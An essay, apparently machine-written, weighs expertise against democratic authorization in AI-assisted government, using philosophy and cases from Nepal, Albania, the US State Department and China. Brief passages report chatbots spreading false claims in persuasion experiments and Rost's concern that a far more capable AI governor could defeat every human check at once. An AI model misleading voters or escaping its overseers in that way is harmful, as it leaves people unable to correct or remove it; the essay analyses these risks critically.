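# Should AI-Assisted Government Aim at Measured Competence or at Democratic Authorization?

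## What does it mean to govern by competence, and what by consent?

One long tradition gives the power to make binding political decisions to the ablest people. Plato argued that ruling takes an expertise most people lack, and that democracy drives out this expertise because politicians win office by flattering what the crowd already thinks. A rival tradition gives this power to whomever the public has chosen, on the ground that people who must live under a decision should have a say in it. Most modern governments mix the two. Voters elect a legislature, which hands interest rates or constitutional disputes to unelected specialists.

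Artificial intelligence has reopened the question of how to mix competence and consent. Panagopoulou (2025) observes in *Artificial intelligence and democracy* that automated systems already play a significant part in government decisions. These systems could aim at officials and decisions that score well, or at keeping power with people whom the public has authorized and can dismiss. "Competence" and "consent" are both ambiguous terms, and a small example helps to clarify them.

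Suppose a town needs a new head for its water authority, which sets the price of water, mends the pipes and tests the tap water. Twelve people apply. The town could examine all twelve and appoint the highest scorer. It could hold an election. Or it could put the three highest scorers on a ballot and let residents choose among them.

### Competence and the score that stands in for it

Competence is the ability to reach good decisions and carry them out, whoever holds it. The town cannot observe it directly, so it relies on measured competence, which is competence as recorded by an indicator such as a test score, a growth figure or a model's rating. The indicator is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they care about. An applicant can get the top score on a hydraulics exam and still freeze when a water main bursts. The gap between score and competence can also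 widen with use. Once jobs depend on the score, applicants start to train for it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

Calling a decision good presupposes some standard of good. Should the authority replace every lead pipe now and raise bills by a fifth, or spread the work over twenty years? An engineer can tell the town what each course costs and how many households it leaves exposed, but that expertise does not settle which course is right. Whoever wrote the examination already chose part of the standard by deciding how many marks go to engineering and how many to dealing with angry customers. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, assert that no established science determines which goal a society should optimize for, and that data-driven methods give too much weight to whatever is easy to measure. They make these claims in a handbook's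 introduction and do not test them, but the lead pipes example suggests they are right about aims. Measured competence should be most useful where people agree on the aim and the indicator lies close to it, as when testing whether a chemist can detect lead in a sample.

### Four tests of authorization

"Consent" is a loose word for the alternative to governing by competence. John Locke held that political authority depends on the consent of each person under it, and David Hume objected that states have almost always begun in violence. Few people have literally agreed to their government. Democratic authorization is a more workable idea, in which the governed grant power through a procedure that gives them an equal say, and can withdraw it.

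The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book still shapes the field according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, separated the granting of consent, which concerns how a representative gets into office, from its withdrawal, which concerns whether constituents can punish the representative afterwards. Neither shows how well the representative does the job. Two further questions matter as much, making four tests in all.

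A public that doesn't set the aims, and can only choose between answers to someone else's question, has less power than it seems to have. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, find this weakness even in citizens' assemblies, which are panels of residents chosen by lot to deliberate on policy. Organizers choose the experts and the priorities, and the assemblies have so far struggled to redefine the issues they are given.

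The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines democracy as collective decision-making with a kind of equality among participants at an essential stage. That equality may mean only one vote each, or it may extend to the debate and bargaining beforehand. The philosopher Philip Pettit wants more than equal votes. In *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, Pettit (2025) notes that political scientists have long defined democracy as the selection of rulers by competitive election, but responds that the Greek word meant a system in which citizens share power equally. On this view, elections are one means to that goal and can fall short of it.

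Contestability is the practical ability of those affected by a decision to challenge it and have it changed. A complaints form that nobody reads does not provide this. Contestability matters even under a kind official because, in Pettit's theory of freedom, a person dominates others by holding an unchecked capacity to interfere with them, whether or not that capacity is used. A water chief who could cut off any household without appeal dominates the town even if no household is ever cut off.

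One question about consent is whether the governed can remove whoever makes the decisions. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) proposes a condition for artificial governors that applies equally well to human ones. Identifiable human institutions must hold the power to override the governor, and using that power must not require abilities they lack. If only the water chief can interpret the safety readings, the council's right to dismiss the chief for unsafe water has little practical force.

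An institution can do well on some of these and badly on others. Voters do not choose central bankers, for instance, but a legislature typically sets the bank's mandate and can change it. Rost argues that this kind of delegation works because the delegating body can monitor the specialist, judge the results and take the power back.

### The right to rule, and the belief in it

The underlying question, as Bagg and Knight (2014) put it in *Legitimacy*, is why anyone is allowed to tell anyone else what to do. Legitimacy is the moral right to rule or to make binding decisions. The Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* applies the question to local municipalities as well as states, so it can fairly be asked of the water authority.

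Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a ruler or a decision is legitimate. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" only in this sense, to mean the faith that participants have in a regime. People can be wrong about this. Residents may trust a chief who has hidden the lead readings for years, or despise one whom they elected fairly. Surveys can measure only the belief. Some theorists don't separate legitimacy from belief so sharply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) includes David Beetham's view that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of their beliefs", meaning the beliefs of the people under it. Even on Beetham's view, though, a high approval rating would not be enough.

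Joseph Raz came close to saying that competence alone could confer the right to govern. On his account, an authority is justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. For example, residents do better by obeying a notice to boil their water than by looking at the water and guessing whether it is safe. David Estlund objected that this confuses an expert with a boss, since knowing the most about pipes doesn't give anyone a right to command. Raz replied that the objection shows only that knowledge is not sufficient for political authority, though it may still be necessary.

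### Better results, or treatment as equals

Arguments for a form of government are either instrumental, based on what it produces, or non-instrumental, based on something valuable in the procedure itself, whatever its results.

Instrumental arguments can support consent as well as competence, and some of the best known favor democracy. Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, because politicians there have an incentive to respond to the poor. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If voters judge independently, vote sincerely and are each right more often than not, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the electorate grows. With 10,000 voters who are each right 51 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the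 time. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 99.97 percent, which is too high, because the expected 5,100 correct votes are only two standard deviations, of about 50 votes each, above half.) If each voter is right only 49 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about 98 percent of the time. Critics add that real voters persuade one another and share biases, so their errors are far from independent.

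The main non-instrumental argument for democracy is that people who share a town disagree about how to run it, and everyone's view of the common interest is fallible and biased toward their own. Thomas Christiano argues that only an equal say lets them all see that they count as equals. In Niko Kolodny's version, people with greater power to use force over others stand above them socially, and only democracy spreads that power evenly.

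Estlund asks why, if fairness alone justifies voting, we shouldn't toss a coin instead, since that is fair too. One answer is that a coin toss gives people equal chances but no say. Estlund's own answer is that people also expect a vote to do better than chance, which makes the case for voting depend partly on its results.

### The three methods compared

The table sets the town's options against the four tests, with a last row for what the tests leave out.

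| | Highest score wins | Election | Top three scorers, then a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aims | Whoever writes the test | Candidates and voters, in the campaign | The test's writers, then voters within what remains |
| Equal say | None in the appointment itself | One vote each, any candidate | One vote each, three candidates |
| Contesting decisions | Needs a separate appeals body | Needs a separate appeals body | Needs a separate appeals body |
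| Removal | Only if the council keeps the power to dismiss | At the next election | At the next election, from a new shortlist |
| Protection against an unqualified head | Good, if the test is good | Weak | A minimum standard, if the test is good |

Whichever way the town selects a head, it also has to create a way for people to contest decisions. How the head can be removed is a separate choice. The town could let an elected council dismiss a head appointed by score, or give an elected head a ten-year term with no way to remove them.

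The political theorist Jane Mansbridge argues that when a candidate already wants what the public wants, choosing carefully at the start is more efficient than monitoring and punishing later. Where interests conflict, the public needs sanctions. A test may find people who understand water, but it is much less likely to find people who will refuse a contractor's favors, so the town will want the power to dismiss officials who accept them.

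The shortlist seems an obvious compromise between competence and consent, but its effect depends on how candidates qualify. Taking the top three excludes the other nine, perhaps including the only candidate who promised to start with the lead pipes in the poorest streets. A one-mark difference between third and fourth place can therefore determine which policies voters get to choose between. A pass mark, which lets everyone who scores above 60 stand, screens out the unqualified and leaves voters a wider choice.

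### Four jobs for an AI

An AI system could enter this story at several points, and the conflict between competence and consent grows sharper from one to the next.

The system could advise, predicting which pipes will fail while the head decides what to dig up. All four tests can then give the same results as before, and the town gains competence while losing little consent. The danger is that the head starts accepting the advice out of habit. If nobody ever rejects the advice, the system is in effect making the decisions, though a high rate of agreement might also mean that the advice is good. To tell these apart, we have to look at what happened when the head had reason to doubt the advice.

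The system could screen candidates, cutting twelve to three. It would then shape the election before anyone votes, and voters may never learn why the other nine were excluded. Panagopoulou recalls Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which learned from the résumés of the company's mostly male engineers and then discriminated against women who applied for technical jobs. A human panel can also be biased, but a council can question and replace its members.

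An AI system could choose the official. Revel and Pénigaud revisit Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a supercomputer briefly interviews a single "voter of the year" and then decides who will run the country. A human still holds the office, gives reasons and hears appeals, but the public has not granted that person any authority. If the same system names the successor, dismissing a bad official only leaves the machine to choose again.

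Finally, the system could decide in the official's place, setting the price and closing the valves itself. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, calls this AI epistocracy if the system is more likely to decide correctly than any humans, alone or together. The case from competence is then as strong as it can be, by definition, but all four tests become harder to meet at once. Revel and Pénigaud give two reasons. People cannot check how a language model weighed their statements, whereas anyone can understand how a ballot counts. And because such a model can produce a plausible justification for almost any output, its stated reasons are of little use for holding it to account. Neither reason counts against using the system as an adviser, which they defend.

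Rost adds that the tests may fail together, because contesting a decision, limiting the system's remit and shutting it down all depend on people's ability to judge its work. A system far more capable than its overseers therefore weakens every check at the same time. Rost is writing about a prospective superintelligence. When the town's engineers can still audit the pipe forecasts, the checks keep much of their force, and the main worry is whether anyone uses them.

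### The two positions, and the ground between

Those who put competence first start from the people whom bad government hurts. Political power is power over others, and Richard Arneson argues that only the interests or rights of those others can justify it. Having cast one vote among thousands is little comfort to a resident poisoned by the tap water. On this view, if an examination or a model reliably finds leaders who keep the water safe, refusing to use it sacrifices people's health to a procedure. One form of this position is epistocracy, or rule by those who know more, for example through extra votes or a veto for the well informed. Another is political meritocracy, which chooses leaders for ability and virtue by examination, appraisal and promotion. Neither requires contempt for the public, whose interests both are meant to serve.

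People who put democratic authorization first argue that residents will still disagree about the lead pipes after every expert has spoken, and that an equal vote settles the matter without placing some people's judgment above everyone else's. They can hold this view without believing that voters choose well. They can also argue that somebody has to certify who is competent, and that if the public cannot remove the certifier, the certifier rules. The power to dismiss also protects the town against mistakes in the test itself, which a better score cannot do.

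Most developed views fall between the two. Pettit, in *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), argues that a democracy can take some decisions away from elected politicians, whose electoral interests distort their judgment, if citizens control government by contesting what it does as well as by voting. Revel and Pénigaud would let AI inform the public and its officials but never bind them. Estlund asks for a procedure that does better than chance and is the best of those all reasonable citizens could accept. On his view, the town may prefer the scored shortlist to an open election because it finds better heads, provided that residents could reasonably accept the test, but it may not hand the choice to a system whose claim to authority they could reasonably reject, even if that system would choose better heads.

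## Where have AI systems already had a hand in choosing or replacing officials?

The town's water authority is imaginary, but real institutions have already used AI in roles close to those the town might have given it. Protesters in Nepal asked a chatbot to suggest a prime minister. Albania gave a chatbot a seat in its cabinet. The US State Department used one to staff its promotion panels, and Communist Party organizations in China adopted software that scores officials. In most of these cases the AI produced text or a score and a person made the choice, sometimes without authorization, though headlines tend to describe the AI as having picked or replaced somebody.

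### Nepal: a chatbot's list and a Discord poll

On September 8, 2025, police in Kathmandu fired on young people who were protesting against corruption and a ban on social media. *How Gen Z-led protests put Nepal's 1st female prime minister in power* (Khandekar and Kandel, 2025) reports that more than 70 people were killed in the unrest. Prime Minister KP Sharma Oli resigned the next day. The army imposed a curfew, and its chief asked the protesters, who had no leader, for a representative to negotiate with.

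Some members of Youth Against Corruption, a server on the chat platform Discord used by Nepali protesters, asked ChatGPT who should be the country's new leader. Hami Nepal, a volunteer group that began in earthquake relief, ran the server. According to The Times' *Nepali protesters use ChatGPT to pick their new leader*, the chatbot returned four names: Sagar Dhakal, an Oxford-trained engineer; Sumana Shrestha, a former education minister; Balen Shah, a rapper who was then mayor of Kathmandu; and Sushila Karki, a 73-year-old former chief justice. When a user pressed for a single pick, the reply leaned toward Karki for the transition because she seemed likely to "command trust across different groups", and mentioned Shah as a possible longer-term leader.

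Another user asked for a comparison between Karki and Harka Sampang, the mayor of the city of Dharan. This time the chatbot's answer depended on the country's aims, which somebody else had to supply. In that answer, Karki was the safer choice if Nepal needed a technocrat to steady the state and prepare elections. Sampang might suit a country that wanted a symbolic turn toward grassroots activism, though national politics could overwhelm him.

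The Times' headline credits ChatGPT with the pick, but the article beneath it credits Hami Nepal. The ballot supports the article, since *‘More egalitarian’* (Al Jazeera, 2025) lists five finalists, and only Karki and Dhakal had also been on ChatGPT's list. Many participants wanted Shah, but the moderators said they could not reach him, and he later endorsed Karki. She also had a record that voters could cite without a chatbot's help. As a judge she had helped to jail a serving minister for corruption in 2012, and in 2017 the government tried and failed to impeach her. ChatGPT's answers probably did not matter very much, though it is impossible to be sure without knowing how many voters had read them.

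Few people voted in the poll. *Nepal's Gen Z Used TikTok and Discord to Win a Historic Election* (Gyawali, 2026) reports 7,586 votes on a server with 154,300 members, with 50 percent for Karki. The Daily Star's *Gen Z chose Nepal’s new PM in Discord ahead of official announcement* cites a South China Morning Post figure of 7,713 ballots in the final round on September 10. On either count, about 5 percent of members voted and about 3,800 people chose Karki, in a country of 30 million. No election office certified a total, so it is impossible to tell which figure is right.

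The voters' identities are also unknown. Accounts were anonymous, many participants lived abroad, and a journalist told Al Jazeera that people could use several accounts to sway the result. Gupta writes in *The Birth of Modern Democracy at a Constitutional Cost* that hackers got into several of the polls. In Chowdhury's *Leaderless and Logged In* (2025), the civic-technology activist Dridhata Silwal recalls that the invitation link passed from person to person, which limited who could join.

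Kiran Garimella, a Rutgers University researcher whom Chowdhury interviewed, suspects that a core of organizers had already settled on a respected, neutral figure and used Discord to "stage a public spectacle of ratification". A Nepali scholar of disinformation told Chowdhury much the same. The suspicion is plausible but unproven, and it fits poorly with Silwal's memory of Hami Nepal's members backing Shah. If the organizers steered the vote toward Karki, they may have settled on her only after Shah dropped out.

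The poll's defenders contrast it with the way politicians had usually chosen leaders, behind closed doors. Fourteen governments from three parties had taken turns in office since 2008. More than 10,000 people joined the debate on the server, and about 6,000 more watched a livestream. Participants who didn't know what dissolving parliament meant could ask someone who did. The process was more open than a party backroom, but it fell far short of giving the governed an equal say, since most of them didn't know the vote was happening.

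The poll had no legal force, and President Ram Chandra Poudel could have ignored it. According to Elcano Royal Institute's *Nepal elects its first female prime minister on Discord*, he and the military leadership accepted the result as a legitimate way out of the crisis. Poudel appointed Karki on September 12, on a shaky legal basis. International IDEA's *Nepal appoints first female prime minister following violent unrest* (2025) explains that the constitution prohibits former Supreme Court judges from holding public office, and that Poudel got around this by invoking exceptional powers under Article 61. Gupta adds that the constitution requires a prime minister to come from the House of Representatives and has no provision for choosing one by an improvised popular vote. Opponents filed 16 petitions against the new government and the dissolution of the House that followed. Ghimire's *Top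 court refuses interim order against Karki government, House dissolution* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court declined in October to intervene before a final hearing.

Karki nearly kept her promise to stay no longer than six months. Nepal voted on March 5, 2026. Shah had joined the Rastriya Swatantra Party (RSP), which had come fourth in the previous general election, according to Chatham House's *Nepal's general election will test the political power of Gen Z* (2026). This time it won 182 of 275 seats, according to Connor's *Nepal* (2026). The Nepali Congress won 38 and Oli's party 25, and Shah defeated Oli in Oli's own constituency. Shah was sworn in as prime minister on March 27, according to Reuters' *Ex-rapper Balendra Shah sworn in as Nepal prime minister* (2026). ChatGPT had named him as a longer-term prospect six months earlier, but he was already the movement's favorite, so his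 victory is little evidence of the chatbot's influence.

Unlike the Discord poll, the election had a register of voters and a legal way to remove the winner. It also made one of the poll's organizers accountable to voters. Sudan Gurung, who led Hami Nepal, had become home minister by August 2026, with a constituency of his own. The Kathmandu Post's *How Home Minister Gurung’s “take back your vote” comment unfolded* (2026) describes his retort to a local party worker who reminded him of a campaign promise to build a laboratory. Gurung's constituents can vote against him at the next election, but nobody had elected him when he was negotiating the formation of a government in September 2025.

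### Albania: a minister made of software

Albania went further, at least on paper, in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella to parliament as the world's first AI government minister. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the state's online services portal. Rama said it would take over decisions on public tenders, the contests in which companies bid for government contracts, and that the process would become free of corruption. The idea is appealing because nobody can bribe a program with cash.

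Opposition members banged on their desks until the speaker suspended the session after 25 minutes. Gazmend Bardhi, who led the opposition Democratic Party's group in parliament, called Diella's status unconstitutional. The constitution requires ministers to be eligible to stand for parliament, and a chatbot is not. The president's decree on the new government avoided this difficulty by making Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. That is a sensible answer to who is accountable, but if Rama controls Diella, the tenders still depend on a politician's honesty, which Diella was meant to prevent.

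In a second legal dispute, the actor Anila Bisha sued the government, alleging that it had used her face and voice for the avatar without permission. The government denies this.

Diella's work in procurement has been slow to begin. In *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a government notice from the Media and Information Agency, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, describes AI in public procurement as a goal still to be reached. The occasion was an agreement under which UNOPS, the United Nations' project and procurement agency, would give Albania's central purchasing body six months of technical support. In October 2026 the minister said the use of AI in procurement would begin that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026).

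Kosova.Today's *Rama luan kartën e inteligjencës artificiale* (2026) reports that on November 17 Rama presented a centralized purchasing system that uses AI and carries Diella's name. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) covers the video message in which Diella introduced the reform, and its *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reports that a second assistant, "Gjoni", is to join Diella. So Diella, the minister responsible for clean tenders, seems to have had no tenders to oversee in its first year.

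Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the agency that built Albania's AI minister. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarizes an inquiry by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the National Agency for the Information Society of rigging tenders in favor of a criminal group and taking kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. They have charged the director, the deputy director and two owners of technology companies, but had not indicted anyone as of August 2026. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets.

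Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to divert money. EFE's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) only notes the irony that an anti-corruption minister's developers were under investigation on its first anniversary. The evidence fits EFE's account better, because the contract to develop Diella is not among the tenders that prosecutors say the group rigged.

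The case still counts against the idea behind Diella, whatever the motive for it. Software that ranks bids impartially cannot stop an official from writing the specification to suit one bidder, and the people who maintain the software can change what it does. It also cannot protect losing bidders. Prosecutors suspect someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him to make him withdraw his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. Those appeals were his legal means of contesting the tenders. Albania's government says Diella's decisions will be auditable, which would help if the auditor is independent. In August the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

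### The United States: choosing the people who choose

In the American case, AI had a modest task that still touched officials' careers. According to Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI*, the State Department told staff in a June 2025 cable that StateChat, an in-house chatbot built on Palantir and Microsoft technology, would help select members of the Foreign Service Selection Boards. These panels review diplomats every year and decide whom to promote or move. The department had already used AI to score applicants to the Foreign Service.

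StateChat would pick the officers who evaluate others for promotion, but would not decide promotions itself. How much this matters depends on its instructions. If the department asks for officers of a certain rank who are free in July, the task is clerical. If it asks for officers with good judgment, the chatbot has to rank people on a quality that its data record poorly, so it will rely on a proxy, perhaps the adjectives in old appraisals. That could produce a board with too many political officers, for example, which might undervalue consular work for years without any single decision looking wrong.

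All this was done under the ordinary chain of command. An elected president nominates the secretary of state, the Senate confirms the nominee, and the department's managers can drop the chatbot as easily as they adopted it. The weak point is that a diplomat who misses a promotion can dispute what the board wrote, but would find it very hard to prove that a different board would have decided otherwise.

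A lottery among qualified officers would also have kept managers from packing the boards with friends, and any diplomat could understand how it worked. StateChat is therefore justified only if it picks better panelists than a lottery would, which the department could test by comparing the decisions of boards picked each way.

Scoring applicants affects them directly, because a low score can end their application before anyone meets them.

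### China: scoring cadres and advising them

The Chinese Communist Party runs the personnel system for the country's officials, or cadres, and has long tied their careers to numerical targets. Software that scores cadres extends this practice. Sixth Tone's *‘Smart Red Cloud’ Tracks Party Cadres’ Ideological Correctness* (2017) describes a platform that Yunshu Weilai, a startup under a university in Chengdu, had been developing since 2012. The Party school of Sichuan province was working with the company to score cadres on ideological correctness and job performance. More than 50 Party organizations across the country had adopted the platform.

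The most ambitious part, called "Portrait of Cadres", used an official's past record to predict their future ideas and behavior. Liang Lihua, the company's head of marketing, said that leaders normally choose cadres in group discussions after studying résumés, and lack the data to do it well. The platform would add data on working ability, education, attendance at Party activities, online comments, marital status and home ownership.

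Liang's complaint about the old method is fair, because a few leaders discussing résumés can promote whomever they like. A common record of performance would at least give a passed-over official evidence to cite. But the platform's inputs are a strange collection of proxies. Attendance at Party events shows only that an official attended. Once officials know that software analyzes their comments, they will write to suit it, and the comments will no longer reveal much about what they believe. A deeper problem is that nobody can check the platform's predictions of officials' "ideas," because ideas can't be observed. The account of what the platform could do comes from the company selling it and includes no figures on accuracy.

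Party leaders authorized the platform and kept the final say, since Liang presented it as a supplement to the existing system. The people the cadres govern had no part in choosing the measures. Zheng Changzhong, an academic at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Sixth Tone that such tools should bring cadres and the public closer so that officials could serve people's needs better. The company's list of inputs doesn't include whether the public thought an official had done so.

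By early 2025, local governments in China were also encouraging officials to use AI in making decisions. Bangkok Post's *Chinese officials told to use DeepSeek AI to help make decisions* reports that An Wei, the Party chief of Zhengzhou, urged senior city officials to use models such as DeepSeek, a Chinese system that had just drawn worldwide attention, for "decision-making, analysis and problem-solving". The city's political research office handed out a training manual. Officials in Laibin, in Guangxi, received similar instructions, and Foshan built DeepSeek into its online government services. According to the article, this was the first time superiors had told Chinese officials to use a particular model for decisions.

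These instructions concern the decisions that officials make, and none of them asks a personnel department to use DeepSeek to grade officials. Humans formally make every decision, but a recommendation from a city's Party chief to use the model probably changes officials' incentives. If a decision fails, an official who followed the model's advice has an excuse, while one who rejected it has to explain why. Officials could therefore get into the habit of accepting the advice even when they privately doubt it.

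### American voters who ask a chatbot

In all these cases a movement or an institution brought the AI in, but individual voters also use it privately. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) found before the November 2026 midterm elections that 21 percent of US adults had used AI to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue, or planned to. The share who did so may be smaller, but it is still a large group of voters by the standards of close races.

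Chatbots vary in how accurately they answer questions about voting. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 percent of the answers to questions about how to vote were wrong or out of date. Claude's error rate was one in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been off. The nonprofit says the ordinary web version gave similar results. Microsoft says it has since improved Copilot's answers.

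Testers can compute an error rate for answers about deadlines and polling places because those questions have correct answers. They cannot do this for advice about whom to vote for, so the test gives little idea of how good that advice is. The practical errors still matter, because a voter who believes a wrong registration deadline can lose an equal say in the election, and a recount would not find the missing vote.

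Chatbots can also change voters' views of candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a model instructed to argue for one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. In the American experiment, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, several times the typical effect of a television advertisement. Opposing voters in Canada and Poland moved about ten points. The models persuaded people mostly by offering facts and evidence, but some of their claims were false. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims.

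In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well many more models could persuade British adults on policy issues rather than candidates. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

A shift of a few points on a scale of support will not change most votes, since someone who moves from strong dislike to mild dislike still votes the other way. The models in these experiments were also instructed to persuade, which a voter's usual chatbot is not. But the company that runs a chatbot writes its instructions and could tell it to persuade. Voters normally can't see those instructions, and the same ones can apply to a chatbot used by millions of people at once.

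### Which of the four jobs each system did

The town could have used an AI to advise the head, screen the candidates, choose the official, or make decisions in the official's place. In most real cases, AI has had a mainly advisory role.

| Case | Job | Who authorized it | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Nepal | Adviser to voters and organizers | Individual users of the server | Poll voters, the organizers, the president |
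| Diella in Albania | Promised as decider; so far an assistant and a spokesperson | The prime minister, under a presidential decree | The prime minister; parliament, by removing the government |
| StateChat in the United States | Chooser of panel members | The State Department's managers | The same managers |
| Smart Red Cloud in China | Screener of cadres | Party organizations | Party leaders |
| DeepSeek in Chinese city offices | Adviser to officials | City Party leaders | The official using it, in principle |
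| Chatbots in the US midterms | Adviser to voters | Each voter | Each voter |

Three of the five finalists in Nepal did not come from ChatGPT's list, so the case does not count as AI screening. Moderators did the screening, and Shah's absence from the ballot probably affected the result more than anything ChatGPT wrote.

StateChat is the only system in the table whose job was to choose people for an official role, and it chose evaluators. It had more formal power than ChatGPT did in Nepal, though far less was at stake. Smart Red Cloud falls somewhere between screening and choosing, depending on how often leaders departed from its scores. If they nearly always promoted the highest scorer, the software was in effect choosing officials.

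Diella's role may change soon. If the purchasing system that Rama presented in November only flags suspicious bids, Diella will be an adviser despite its title. If the system discards bids before an official reads them, it will be screening. If it awarded contracts without a person's signature, it would be the first system here to decide in an official's place, and a company that lost a contract would need someone other than Diella to hear its appeal.

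## What is the argument for giving power to those who know more?

Edi Rama promised that software would award contracts more honestly than Albania's officials did. His promise is a recent case of an old argument for epistocracy, the argument that some answers to political questions are better than others, that some people are more likely to find them, and that those people should therefore hold more power. Even Estlund accepts both premises, though not the conclusion. Epistocracy's defenders disagree about how much power knowledge should bring and whether anyone can know what a society ought to want.

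### Plato's ship and Mill's extra votes

In Plato's *The Republic*, Socrates compares a city to a ship. The captain is taller and stronger than the crew, but a little deaf, short-sighted and a poor navigator. The sailors quarrel over the helm, though none of them has learned to steer, and they are ready to cut to pieces anyone who says that steering can be taught. They pester the captain, drug him and raid the stores, and they call anyone who helps them an able seaman. They dismiss the true pilot, who studies the stars and the winds, as a "star-gazer".

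Readers usually take the captain in Plato's ship analogy to be the citizens and the sailors to be the politicians who compete to manage them. On that reading, Plato is complaining less about stupid voters than about a contest that rewards skill at taking power more than skill at governing. But a pilot only knows how to reach a harbor, and somebody else normally chooses which one. Plato's answer is that philosophers know the good itself, so they can choose the destination as well as the route. Few later defenders of epistocracy have claimed that their preferred rulers would have such knowledge.

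John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), wanted almost every adult to have a vote, but not an equal one. He expected manual laborers to be the majority of a full electorate, and he feared poor political judgment and laws made in the interest of a single class. He argued that when two people who share a business disagree, one has to give way, and it is less unjust if the less wise one does. He applied this only to joint concerns, since people may follow their own opinion in purely private matters, however much wiser their neighbor is. He also thought that people are insulted by being denied any vote, but not by someone else's opinion being given more weight.

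Mill admitted that nobody can tell which of two individuals is wiser, but he thought the comparison could be made roughly for large groups. Until there was a trustworthy national examination, he would have given extra votes by occupation, so that after about three years in the job a foreman might get more votes than a laborer, and a banker more than a tradesman. University graduates and members of the professions would qualify too. He also insisted on voluntary examinations, so that even the poorest person could earn the extra votes by passing. He rejected wealth as a permanent test because it depends so much on luck, though he would have kept the double votes that some property owners already had until there was a better test.

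Occupation is a poor measure of judgment, because it also reflects a person's class. Mill's safeguard was to limit extra votes so that the people who held them could never outvote everyone else combined. This limit protects the majority from the educated, but it doesn't make the educated more likely to be right.

Mill would have favored unequal voting even if equal voting produced good laws. He believed that institutions shape character, and that citizens should not learn from their constitution that ignorance deserves as much power as knowledge.

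### Brennan's jury

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), the philosopher Jason Brennan starts with the people subject to bad decisions. He imagines three juries. The first ignores the trial and convicts anyway, the second relies on wishful thinking and bizarre conspiracy theories, and the third convicts a defendant for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that the state may not enforce any of these verdicts, even one that happens to be correct. This holds even if the same jurors decided all their other cases well, because the defendant's freedom depends on this case.

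Brennan derives the competence principle from these examples, which holds that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, because of a decision made by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body, or made in an incompetent or unreasonable way. Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) states this as a presumption that other considerations could outweigh.

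The argument then extends the principle from juries to voters. Governments also impose serious decisions by force, so the principle covers police officers, judges and ministers. It covers voters too, because they decide who will hold the highest offices. If most voters choose at random or out of racism, they wrong everyone else who has to live under the result, including children and resident foreigners, who had no vote.

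Brennan claims only that incompetent people are not entitled to rule others, not that experts are entitled to rule. This is meant to avoid Estlund's objection that being an expert doesn't make someone the boss. Estlund also argues that reasonable people will never agree on where competence begins, which would make any test for voters unjust. Brennan grants this for the sake of argument and asks whether such a test would be more unjust than universal suffrage. Voting ages already exclude some competent 17-year-olds, and few people find this intolerable. Brennan thinks a voter exam would be about as unjust as a voting age, whereas universal suffrage is about as unjust as enforcing verdicts from juries known to be incompetent.

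Most of the argument depends on that last comparison, and it seems to me the weakest part.

In Brennan's examples, jurors and voters admit how they decided. A court can overturn a verdict on evidence like that, but nobody has comparable evidence about how millions of people chose their votes in a secret ballot. An exam would not provide that evidence because it tests what voters know rather than how they decide, so a well-informed racist would pass.

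### How ignorant are voters, and does it matter?

Brennan attributes voter ignorance to incentives. A single vote almost never decides a national election, so studying economics to vote well takes far more effort than the likely benefit justifies, even for people who care about others. Political scientists call this rational ignorance.

Voters' ignorance alone might do little harm. Suppose 10,000 people vote on two options, one of which is better. If 1,000 of them know which one and the other 9,000 guess at random, the better option will get about 5,500 votes on average and is practically certain to win. This is the "miracle of aggregation", in which random errors cancel out. But if 60 percent of the uninformed vote for the worse option, the better one gets about 4,600 votes and loses. So the case against voters depends on showing that they tend to make the same mistakes.

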